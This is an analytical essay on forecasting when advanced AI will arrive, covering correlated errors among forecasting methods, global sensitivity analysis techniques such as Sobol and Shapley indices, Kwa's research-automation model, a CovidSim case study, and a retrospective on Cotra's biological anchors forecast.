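Suppose three methods are averaged with equal weights, and each has an error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.58s, so the combined forecast should be much narrower. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors it is 0.82s, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.97s, which is hardly any improvement over a single method.

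All three methods use the same projection of effective compute to turn a required level into a date. If growth in computing power slows sooner than projected, all three dates move later. Halstead mentioned that nobody had updated the model's input series since December and that he had since come to expect more investment in AI. All three methods also use the fit to present-day uplift, even when time horizon or revenue sets the target.

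The project found a shared error of this kind while preparing the August version. The model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up its own development, which was becoming false, and used this assumption to calculate how much effective compute lay behind today's trends. Keeping the assumption would have made the model underestimate the effective compute needed for each further step along a trend, and so predict arrival too early. Comparing the methods does not reveal a mistake like this if they are all calibrated in the same way.

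Kokotajlo's ranges also suggest that the methods' errors are far from independent. The 80% range for his uplift method is four and a half years wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 years if the distribution is normal. Three independent draws with that much error would fall within six months of one another only about 2% of the time. More likely, much of the uncertainty comes from inputs that the methods share, so agreement between them is weak evidence that those inputs are right.

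The same people also chose the values for every method. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. Such a bias could easily affect the forecast, because nobody knows what revenue corresponds to Automated Coder. If revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, raising the estimate tenfold delays arrival by 14 to 17 months. A forecaster who already expects arrival around 2028 could choose a threshold that gives that date without noticing that the expectation had guided the choice.

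Kokotajlo also compared reality with the scenario *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He saw this as further convergence and moved his forecast one month earlier, about a quarter of the way towards the 75% date. The comparison adds observations from the 16 months since the scenario appeared, but the scenario's dates are not an outsider's opinion, because Kokotajlo helped write it.

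A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method, without seeing the other methods' results. Agreement between the methods would mean more if they also used separate projections of computing power.

### Weight on none of the methods

The mixture so far assumes that at least one method is roughly right. A forecaster who doubts this can add a catch-all distribution H(t) with its own weight w₀:

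F(t) = (1 − w₀) × M(t) + w₀ × H(t)

where M(t) is the mixture of the explicit methods. H(t) is the forecaster's view of when the milestone would arrive if all of them were wrong. It could come from a survey of experts, from how long comparable technologies took, or from plain judgement.

Halstead's adjustment can be read this way. The model gave 70% for arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. If the model's 2035 figure is rounded to 90%, a catch-all weight of 20% fits his adjusted figures when H gives 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. A weight of 25% fits just as well when H gives 30% and 50%. The weight cannot be below one-seventh, or about 14%, because H would then need a negative probability of arrival by 2030. His two figures therefore imply a substantial chance that the model is wrong but do not determine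 its exact size.

The catch-all has its greatest effect on the tails. Suppose the explicit methods are all but certain that arrival will have happened by 2040. The combined forecast then reaches 90% only when

H(t) = 1 − 0.1 / w₀

provided that this date falls after 2040. With a catch-all weight of 20%, the 90th percentile of the whole forecast is the median of H. With 30%, it is the date at which H reaches 67%. All the work on uplift, revenue and time horizon has almost no influence on the 90th percentile in these cases, because a distribution that the forecaster may have sketched in a minute determines it. Adding a fixed delay to the model's dates, as in the correction δ for Lifland's December forecast, has a different effect. It moves every percentile by the same amount and leaves the range as narrow as before.

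Past model errors are the natural guide to w₀, but the record here is very short. When the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder milestone, Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. In August he again lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown problems, but by less, because the new model had been tested more. One success is weak evidence that unknown errors will always be in the same direction.

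The next surprise came in November, when Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress far more than any of their August distributions had made likely. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter author thezvi, quotes Lifland as moving his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, from around 2030 to 2027. Reweighting three methods that agreed with one another could not have produced a change that large. Both Lifland and Halstead had expected unknown factors to delay arrival, but a catch-all that represents real ignorance should also put some probability on dates earlier than any of the methods give.

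## Varying all the inputs together

One-at-a-time analysis cannot show what happens when two inputs are unusual together. In the uplift formula, lowering present uplift from 2x to 1.04x delays Automated Coder by 23 months, and lengthening the doubling time from five months to eight delays it by 13. Adding both delays to the central forecast of 21 months gives 57 months, but the formula gives 71 when both inputs change. The extra 14 months are an interaction, because the lower starting value adds 4.6 doublings and the slower trend makes each of them three months longer.

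The same error occurs with fast combinations. With a present uplift of 4x and a doubling time of two months, the formula puts Automated Coder five months away. Adding the months that each change saves on its own makes it seem only weeks away.

### The unexplored corners

The geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis first appeared in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). A short version comes from Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Rescale every input so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of two inputs then fill a square, those of three inputs fill a cube, and those of ten fill a ten-dimensional hypercube. A one-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves along one axis by at most one half. It can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point it visits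 lies within a sphere that touches the faces from the inside. With n inputs, the sphere's share of the cube's volume is

share = π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, so that Γ(n/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of n/2 when n is even. The share is 79% for two inputs and 52% for three. For ten inputs it is π⁵ / (1,024 × 120) = 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. For the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model it is about two parts in ten quadrillion. Even these figures are generous, because the analysis visits only a few lines inside the sphere.

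The argument shows how little of the space the analyst has looked at, not that the result is wrong. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, points on the axes are enough to predict the result everywhere else, including the corners. No sample of practical size fills a ten-dimensional space either, but random points land away from the axes, where interactions show up. An analyst who never leaves the axes cannot find out whether the effects add up.

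UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) estimates that about 96% of the analyses published in 2014 had this flaw. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that analysts move one input at a time because the model is less likely to crash and changes in the output are easier to interpret. They also suspect a less respectable motive, since varying everything can produce an inconveniently wide range of results. A client who commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, for example, may not want to hear that the project could bring either large gains or large losses.

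### Monte Carlo sampling

The simplest way to vary all the inputs together is Monte Carlo sampling, the usual method of uncertainty analysis. Each run of the model uses one random draw from every input's distribution.

The uplift formula has the form

T = D × L

where D is the doubling time and L is the number of doublings from today's uplift to the target. Suppose, for illustration, that D is normally distributed with a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 1.5, and L with a mean of 4.25 doublings and a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are independent. The wait T then has a mean of 21.25 months and a standard deviation of 8.2.

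With the anchors fixed, as in the earlier break-even question, arrival before 2028, roughly 16 months after the August forecast, requires a doubling time of 3.8 months or less. That has a probability of about 20% under this distribution. When L varies as well, the probability of arrival before 2028 rises to about 28%. In the runs that arrive by then, D averages 3.6 months and L averages 3.5 doublings, so a typical early arrival combines a fairly fast trend with a fairly short distance.

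The number of runs needed depends on the precision the forecaster wants, not on the number of inputs. The standard error of the estimated mean is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the output and N is the number of runs. In this example, 1,000 runs give the mean to within about a quarter of a month and the 28% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Halving those errors takes four times as many runs. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) point out in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* that quasi-random sequences spread the points more evenly than random sampling does, leaving smaller gaps in the input space.

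The same runs also provide a rough sensitivity analysis, with no need for more. The forecaster can plot the output against each input, or fit a linear regression and compare the coefficients. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (Newman, Naha and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the regression's ranking should be trusted only if the regression explains at least 70% of the variance. It explains 97% for D × L, but can easily explain less than 70% for a model with strong curvature or interactions.

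### Morris screening

When a model has dozens of inputs and each run is slow, it helps to find out early which inputs the forecaster can ignore. In 1991 Morris proposed a method for this in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It repeats one-at-a-time analysis from many random starting points. At each point, the elementary effect of input i is

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

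where Δ is a fixed step. After changing one input, the analyst keeps the new value and changes the next, so a chain of k + 1 runs gives one elementary effect for each of k inputs. With r chains the cost is r(k + 1) runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) applies the method to a model of material strength with only 44 runs.

Two numbers summarise the effects of each input. One is the average of their absolute values, μ*, and the other is their standard deviation, σ. They sort the inputs into the groups that *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes:

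- a small μ* means that the input hardly matters anywhere
- a large μ* with a small σ means that it has much the same effect everywhere
- a large σ means that its effect depends on the starting point, because the function curves or because the input interacts with others

In the example, adding one month to D adds L months to the wait, so the effect of D depends on the value of L. When each input moves by one standard deviation, the average effect is 6.4 months for D and 5.0 months for L, with a σ of 1.5 months for both. T is a straight-line function of each input when the other is fixed, so all the variation in these effects comes from the interaction. The method does not distinguish interaction from curvature, so the analyst can identify the cause here only from the formula.

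### Sobol indices

Morris screening ranks the inputs without saying what share of the uncertainty each one causes. Sobol indices provide those shares. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the output Y splits in exactly one way into a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on:

Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

The first-order index of an input is its own part divided by the total:

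Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the output, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as Xᵢ changes. The index is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of Xᵢ.

The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-order index of Xᵢ is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew every input except Xᵢ. When it is close to zero, the forecaster can fix Xᵢ at any reasonable value. A first-order index of zero would not justify that, because Xᵢ might still matter through interactions with other inputs.

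For T = D × L, both indices take a few lines by hand. For a given D, the average wait is 4.25 × D, and for a given L it is 5 × L. So

V_D = 4.25² × 1.5² = 40.6

V_L = 5² × 1² = 25.0

V_DL = 1.5² × 1² = 2.25

and the total variance is 67.9, the square of 8.2 months.

| Part of the variance | First-order share | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time D | 60% | 63% |
| Number of doublings L | 37% | 40% |
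| Interaction of D and L | 3% | – |

The total indices sum to 103% because each includes the interaction. An input's share of the variance overstates how much narrower the forecast would become if that input were known. Learning D exactly would remove 60% of the variance, but the typical standard deviation would fall by only 37%, from 8.2 months to 5.2.

The interaction's 3% share of the variance is an average over the whole distribution. Its effect is negligible near the centre and largest in the corners, where both inputs are far from their means, as with the 14 months above. The share also grows as the ranges widen, and would be 11% if both standard deviations were half of their means.

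Most models are too complicated for this kind of algebra, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. A common scheme, which Puy and colleagues describe, starts with two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, with N rows each. For each input, the analyst makes a further copy of A in which only that input's column comes from B. Each row of the copy differs from the same row of A in a single input, so any difference in output comes from that input. The estimator proposed by Jansen uses this directly:

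STᵢ ≈ Σ [f(row of A) − f(same row with input i from B)]² / (2N × Var(Y))

Puy and colleagues compared eight such formulas across random combinations of test functions, input distributions and sample sizes. Jansen's was among the most accurate, both at ranking inputs and at estimating their indices.

Estimating both indices for k inputs takes N(k + 2) runs, according to *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018). For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a minimum of 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs. The table uses 1,000 rows for the Sobol indices and ten chains for Morris.

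| Method | What the forecaster learns | Runs for 8 inputs | Runs for 33 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, both ends | Swing of each input around the centre | 17 | 67 |
| Monte Carlo | Full distribution of the output | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Morris screening | Which inputs to ignore | 90 | 340 |
| Sobol indices | Each input's share of the variance | 10,000 | 35,000 |

The number of runs doesn't matter for a one-line formula, but if a simulation takes an hour per run on a single machine, 340 runs take two weeks and 35,000 take four years. Analysts with slow models therefore often use Morris screening to discard most of the inputs, then calculate Sobol indices only for the rest. This is reasonably safe, since the study of pulmonary circulation cites earlier work in which Morris results agreed well with total Sobol indices.

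### Shapley effects for correlated inputs

Splitting the variance into shares assumes that the inputs are independent, but inputs estimated from the same data rarely are independent. As with the fitted trend lines for time horizon, a shorter doubling time tends to go with a higher current level, and so with fewer remaining doublings. D and L are then positively correlated, and the sum of the Sobol indices is no longer meaningful.

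For linear models with two normally distributed inputs, exact formulas appear in Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. Near its centre, D × L is roughly the linear function 4.25 × D + 5 × L − 21.25. With a correlation of 0.5 between D and L, the formulas give these results:

| Measure | D | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 81% | 69% | 150% |
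| Total Sobol index | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| Shapley effect | 56% | 44% | 100% |

The first-order index of D is high because learning D also reveals something about L. The total index is low because a forecaster who already knows L learns less from D. So D explains 81% of the variance when the forecaster learns it first and 31% when it comes second. Its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 56%. The same averaging over orders divided Kokotajlo's revision between the doubling time and the required horizon.

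With d inputs, the average runs over every order in which the forecaster could learn them:

Shᵢ = Σ [|u|! × (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] × [c(u and i) − c(u)]

Here u is a set of inputs already known, |u| is the number of inputs in it, and c(u) is the share of the variance that knowing them removes. The sum covers every set that leaves out input i. Shapley effects are never negative and sum to one, so they make it easy to rank inputs even when the inputs are correlated. For independent inputs, they divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so in the independent version of the example D gets 61.5% and L gets 38.5%.

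Because of the equal division, an input that the model never uses can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that the model does use. Iooss and Prieur consider a model whose output is X₁, with an unused second input X₂ that has a correlation ρ with X₁. The Shapley effect of X₂ is ρ²/2, or 32% for a correlation of 0.8. Its total Sobol index is zero, which correctly shows that the model does not use it. A forecaster with correlated inputs should therefore also check the Sobol indices, and interpret each by its definition without expecting them to sum to one.

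Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. For a test function with only three inputs, Iooss and Prieur needed 730,000 evaluations. To reduce the computation, they fitted a fast statistical approximation to 200 runs of the function and evaluated that instead. When they used only 50 runs, the approximation and the estimated effects were both much worse.

### The ranges decide the ranking

All of these indices, like swings, depend on the chosen ranges as well as on the function. If new data on the trend halve the standard deviation of D from 1.5 months to 0.75, the ranking reverses, even though the function and the central forecast stay the same.

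| Standard deviation of D | Standard deviation of L | Share of D | Share of L | Interaction | Standard deviation of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1 doubling | 60% | 37% | 3% | 8.2 months |
| 0.75 months | 1 doubling | 28% | 70% | 2% | 6.0 months |
| 1.5 months | 2 doublings | 27% | 67% | 6% | 12.2 months |

When inputs are multiplied, the one with the larger standard deviation relative to its mean has the larger share. That ratio starts at 30% for D and 24% for L, so L would have the larger share if D's standard deviation were below about 1.2 months.

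L is more uncertain in the last row, which reverses the ranking. This row may well be the most realistic of the three, because the estimates of present uplift range from 1.04x to 4x, or from 8.9 to 2.7 doublings. A result such as "the doubling time drives 60% of the uncertainty" therefore partly reflects how confident the forecaster is in each input.

Researchers who apply these methods to physical systems have the same problem. Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges particularly critical in their tests on models of rivers and crops. Some combinations of inputs to the crop model produced plants with impossibly dense leaves, so they narrowed the ranges until the plants looked plausible. They also cite a proposal to repeat the whole analysis with many different sets of ranges, but the literature on their models offered too few ranges for them to try it. Forecasters of AI have even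 less evidence for choosing ranges, because they have no set of finished forecasts to help them rule out implausible combinations.

Modellers may also distort the ranges deliberately, adjusting the uncertainty of their inputs until the output looks acceptable. Saltelli and colleagues warn of this and recommend checking for both inflated and deflated ranges.

### Kwa's eight-input model of AI research

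Kwa's February 2026 note for METR is a rare AI forecast that varies its inputs together and publishes the result. He simplified the AI Futures Model mostly by removing whole mechanisms. The smaller model leaves out time horizon (and with it the doubling difficulty growth factor), and it does not treat research judgement as a separate skill. Two equations remain. With A for the efficiency of AI software, H for human labour, C for computing power and f for the share of research tasks that AI can automate,

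dA/dt = (H / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × A))^v)

The first equation gives the speed of software progress. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and a higher β makes improvements harder to find as software gets better.

The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can automate at each level of effective compute, C × A. AI can automate half of the tasks when effective compute equals E. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, and v sets how steep the curve is.

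| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of further software improvement, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |

Kwa drew the inputs independently from triangular distributions, which peak inside the range and fall to zero at its ends. He describes the values as educated guesses. The note gives its median date for 99% automation as "late 2032" in one place and "mid-2032" in another. In most simulations, research output reached between 300 and 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

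His sensitivity plot lets the other inputs vary at each value of the one under test, so it avoids the main weakness of one-at-a-time analysis. It is close to the curve behind a first-order Sobol index, except that it uses the median output instead of the average. An input that matters only through interactions would still produce a flat curve, so the plot cannot reveal it.

Automation slowness stood out in the plot alongside β because, under the second equation, going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). That factor is about 1,000 (10 doublings) at the low end of Kwa's range for 1/v and 240 million (28 doublings) at the high end. Kwa's colleague David Rein would start the range at 2.1 instead of 1.5. If the distribution kept its shape, this change would reduce the input's variance by 40% and shift the forecast later.

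β has a milder effect, with a median of 2034 even at 0.9. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires high values of both inputs, although high slowness alone is enough in his plot. A grid of medians for pairs of values would show how late the date becomes when both are high.

Lifland objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the sampling. A symmetric triangular distribution puts only 2% of its probability in the top tenth of its range, so two independent inputs both fall there about once in 2,500 draws. If AI is slow to automate research that gets harder quickly, the two inputs are correlated and late dates are much more likely than in the simulation. The note also gives only one path for future computing power, so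 the samples include no unexpected collapse in investment.

### Nineteen inputs to an epidemic model

CovidSim is a simulation from Imperial College London that follows individuals as they meet and infect one another. The UK government relied partly on it to plan its response to COVID-19 in March 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) carried out a thorough global sensitivity analysis of CovidSim in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*.

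The model has 940 inputs, many of which aren't used in simulations of COVID-19. With advice from the developers, Edeling and colleagues selected 60 to vary in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that affected the results. They gave each one a uniform distribution over a range taken from data or expert opinion, and treated them as independent.

A grid with three values for each of the 19 inputs would need more than a billion runs. Edeling and colleagues instead began with one value for each input and fitted a polynomial to the results. They then added values only for the inputs, and combinations of inputs, where new runs differed most from the polynomial's predictions. This took 3,000 runs per scenario on a supercomputer. They calculated the Sobol indices from the final polynomial.

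They analysed two scenarios, both with social distancing, isolation of cases, household quarantine and closures of schools and universities. In the stricter scenario, closures and distancing began when weekly intensive-care admissions passed 60 and ended when they fell below 15. In the looser one the thresholds were 400 and 300, and the virus was slightly more infectious. Three inputs dominated the predicted number of deaths in both:

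| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Community contacts under social distancing, relative to normal | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Delay before isolation of cases begins | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days |
| Latent period, between infection and becoming infectious | 4.59 days | 3 to 6 days |

Their first-order indices added up to about 50% of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67% in the looser one. All 19 indices summed to a little under 80% and roughly 90%, respectively, so interactions caused about a tenth to a fifth of the variance. The ranking also changed over time. The latent period mattered most at the very beginning, when it controlled how fast the first infections multiplied, and then quickly lost influence.

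The width of the input ranges explains only part of this ranking. The delay before isolation could be as much as 3.5 times its default, whereas many other inputs varied by only 20% in each direction. But the delay before household quarantine had the same range and mattered much less.

Edeling and colleagues acknowledge that a range of 20% could as well have been 15%, so they also measured how much the model amplifies the uncertainty in its inputs. They divided the standard deviation by the mean for each input and for the predicted deaths, averaged the results for inputs and output separately, and took the ratio of the output average to the input average. The inputs averaged 0.195. The output averaged 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the model amplified uncertainty by factors of 3.1 and 2.0. By the same measure, the product D × L amplifies it by a factor of 1.4.

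The published forecast for the stricter scenario was 8,700 deaths after 800 days, and the current version of the code predicts 9,500. The average over the sampled inputs was almost double the 9,500, with a small probability of a total five or six times the published one. The actual number of deaths was still well outside the predicted distribution. Edeling and colleagues fixed the virus's initial reproduction number (how many people each case infects) and the intensive-care thresholds within each scenario, so they calculated no sensitivity index for either, even though the predictions were very sensitive to both.

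### Choosing what to measure next

A ranking of inputs is mainly useful for deciding which one to research further. The first-order index suits this purpose because it gives the expected reduction in forecast variance from learning an input exactly. Real studies only reduce the uncertainty in an input, so the forecaster should also estimate how large each reduction would be. In the D × L example, a study that halves the standard deviation of D reduces the variance of the forecast by 47%, and one that halves the standard deviation of L reduces it by 30%. The forecaster should therefore study D, the doubling time, first unless the study of L is much cheaper or more likely to succeed.

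The ranking no longer holds after that study. L now accounts for 70% of the remaining variance, so the next study should examine present uplift or the target.

The size of the indices matters as well as their order. Newman and colleagues give the example of three inputs with scaled indices of 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30. These can be ranked, but the ranking gives almost no reason to study one input before another. If the indices are 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02, the forecaster should collect data on the second input and can probably hold the third constant.

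In Kwa's model, automation slowness and β stand out in the ranking. He suggests several ways to measure automation slowness, such as repeating uplift studies over time, giving older AI systems the tasks for which people now use newer ones, and counting how many kinds of work become automated each year. Estimating β depends on measuring algorithmic progress, and he considers current estimates of that progress highly uncertain.

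## The biological anchors forecast of 2020, checked against events

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the best-known forecast of advanced AI in the early 2020s. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a project could first afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050. She published her spreadsheet, so others could change the inputs, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with what happened.

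She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The model compares two quantities that change over time:

required FLOP = requirement with 2020 algorithms / improvement in algorithms since 2020

affordable FLOP = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

The forecast date is the first year in which the second reaches the first.

### Six anchors and their weights

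Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. Each estimate is an anchoring method that sets a target.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
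| Genome | Brain-like model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-like model, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case, she assumed, no transformative model would arrive this century.

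The three neural-network anchors share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Her central value was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them, with α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It is not the same as METR's time horizon. With 22 trillion data points and a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives

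10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

which is close to the short-horizon median.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Short horizons seemed enough for a lot of valuable work, such as answering customers' calls or completing code, because most feedback comes quickly. But a transformative model might also have to learn new skills over months, and each attempt would be one very long data point. She gave the most weight to the medium range because researchers could probably shorten the horizon by breaking tasks into parts or training on quicker substitutes for the final result.

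She also reasoned that if the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, a game-playing system, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

The weight on "none of these" has a large effect on the median. Cotra used 10% but thought 25% would be defensible. The higher weight would multiply every probability of arrival this century by 75/90, so the median would move 12 years later, to about 2064, when her original forecast reached 60%.

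### From required computation to a date

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the trend rates that the forecast assumed. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

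The starting values for 2025 were $1 billion of spending and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which together buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor the requirement halves every two years, so by 2025 it has fallen from 3 × 10^34 to 5.3 × 10^33. The gap at the start of 2025 is then

log₂(5.3 × 10^33 / 4 × 10^26) = 23.7 doublings

and the three trends together close it at

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.4 doublings a year

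The two quantities meet after 16.9 years, in late 2041.

The limits on algorithmic progress and spending delay this a little, to late 2043 if both are treated as hard stops. Cotra capped the total algorithmic improvement for this anchor at 1,000-fold, which is reached in 2040. If US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, spending reaches its limit of about $400 billion in 2042. The same calculation for the other anchors gives a wide range of dates.

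| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total improvement | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2027 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2062 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2077 |

Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution instead of a single number and combined the distributions by weight. According to Epoch AI, the resulting median was 2052, with 8% probability by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

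The full median is later than the medium-horizon date partly because affordable computation grows more slowly once spending reaches its limit, at 0.44 doublings a year instead of 0.9. If the cumulative probability is still a few points short of 50% at that point, it takes years to make up the difference.

### Why a logarithm does not tame these targets

In the uplift formula, raising the target from 20x to 32x added only 0.7 of a doubling. In the biological anchors forecast, the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings, and the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 43 doublings. At 1.4 doublings a year, 43 doublings would take 31 years, but progress slows after 2040, so their dates in the table are 50 years apart.

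The weights therefore matter much more here than they did for the three methods of August 2026, which gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor would add almost ten percentage points to the probability of arrival by the late 2040s.

### How far other people moved the date

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, kept the model's structure but changed the inputs he disagreed with. He gave a best guess and an aggressive version.

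| Input or output | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain | 10x | 0.3x | 0.1x |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
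| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

The model's size has a larger effect than the table suggests. In the neural-network formula, a smaller model performs less computation per second and has fewer parameters, so it needs less data. If P shrinks in proportion to F, training FLOP falls with F^1.8. Hobbhahn's best guess is a model about 30 times smaller, which reduces the training requirement roughly 500-fold, or nine doublings. That equals more than six years of progress at Cotra's full rate.

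Hobbhahn said he had collected his disagreements before seeing how they changed the forecast date, and would have reported a later date if they had produced one. One of them, his assumption that hardware prices improve more slowly, does make the date later. In December 2023 he moved his own median to 2030 or earlier.

Cotra also revised her forecast in August 2022, moving her median to 2040 and raising the probability of arrival by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she had lowered the target from a model that could do nearly everything a remote scientific worker does to one that could automate most AI research, which she thought would soon produce the rest. She also found short horizons more plausible for this narrower task. In addition, she had underestimated the 2020 value of FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold, but at 1.4 doublings a year, correcting it brings the forecast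 forward by only 2.3 years.

Her reasons included faster research as investment grows, but not a new estimate of the underlying algorithmic trend. In the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years when newer data suggested one year. Another comment pointed out that the figure in her main source was 16 months.

Tom Davidson's 2023 revision changed the model's structure to allow for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

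New inputs could also make the forecast later. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with superforecasters' answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, taken from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The model then gave a 35% probability by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with the median between those dates. The superforecasters' median for spending on the largest training run was $35 million by the end of 2024, against Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. At Cotra's growth rates, that difference accounts for only about 3.5 years of delay, so slower trends must account for most of it. By 2023, Hadshar reported that some of the superforecasters' forecasts were already wrong, even though they were made two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date.

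At the other extreme, a commenter recalled setting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and getting a median of about 2030.

### Assumed and observed growth

Events can already show whether the forecast's trend rates were right, but not yet whether its 2050 arrival date was. Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's version with Epoch AI's data and projections. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

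Because the growth rates multiply, their logarithms add, so the shortfall can be split between them with no remainder. The figure below for assumed growth in physical computation is the overall 3.6x divided by the 1.3x for algorithms.

| Quantity | Assumed growth per year | Observed growth per year | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8x | 3.6x | 24% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x | 76% |

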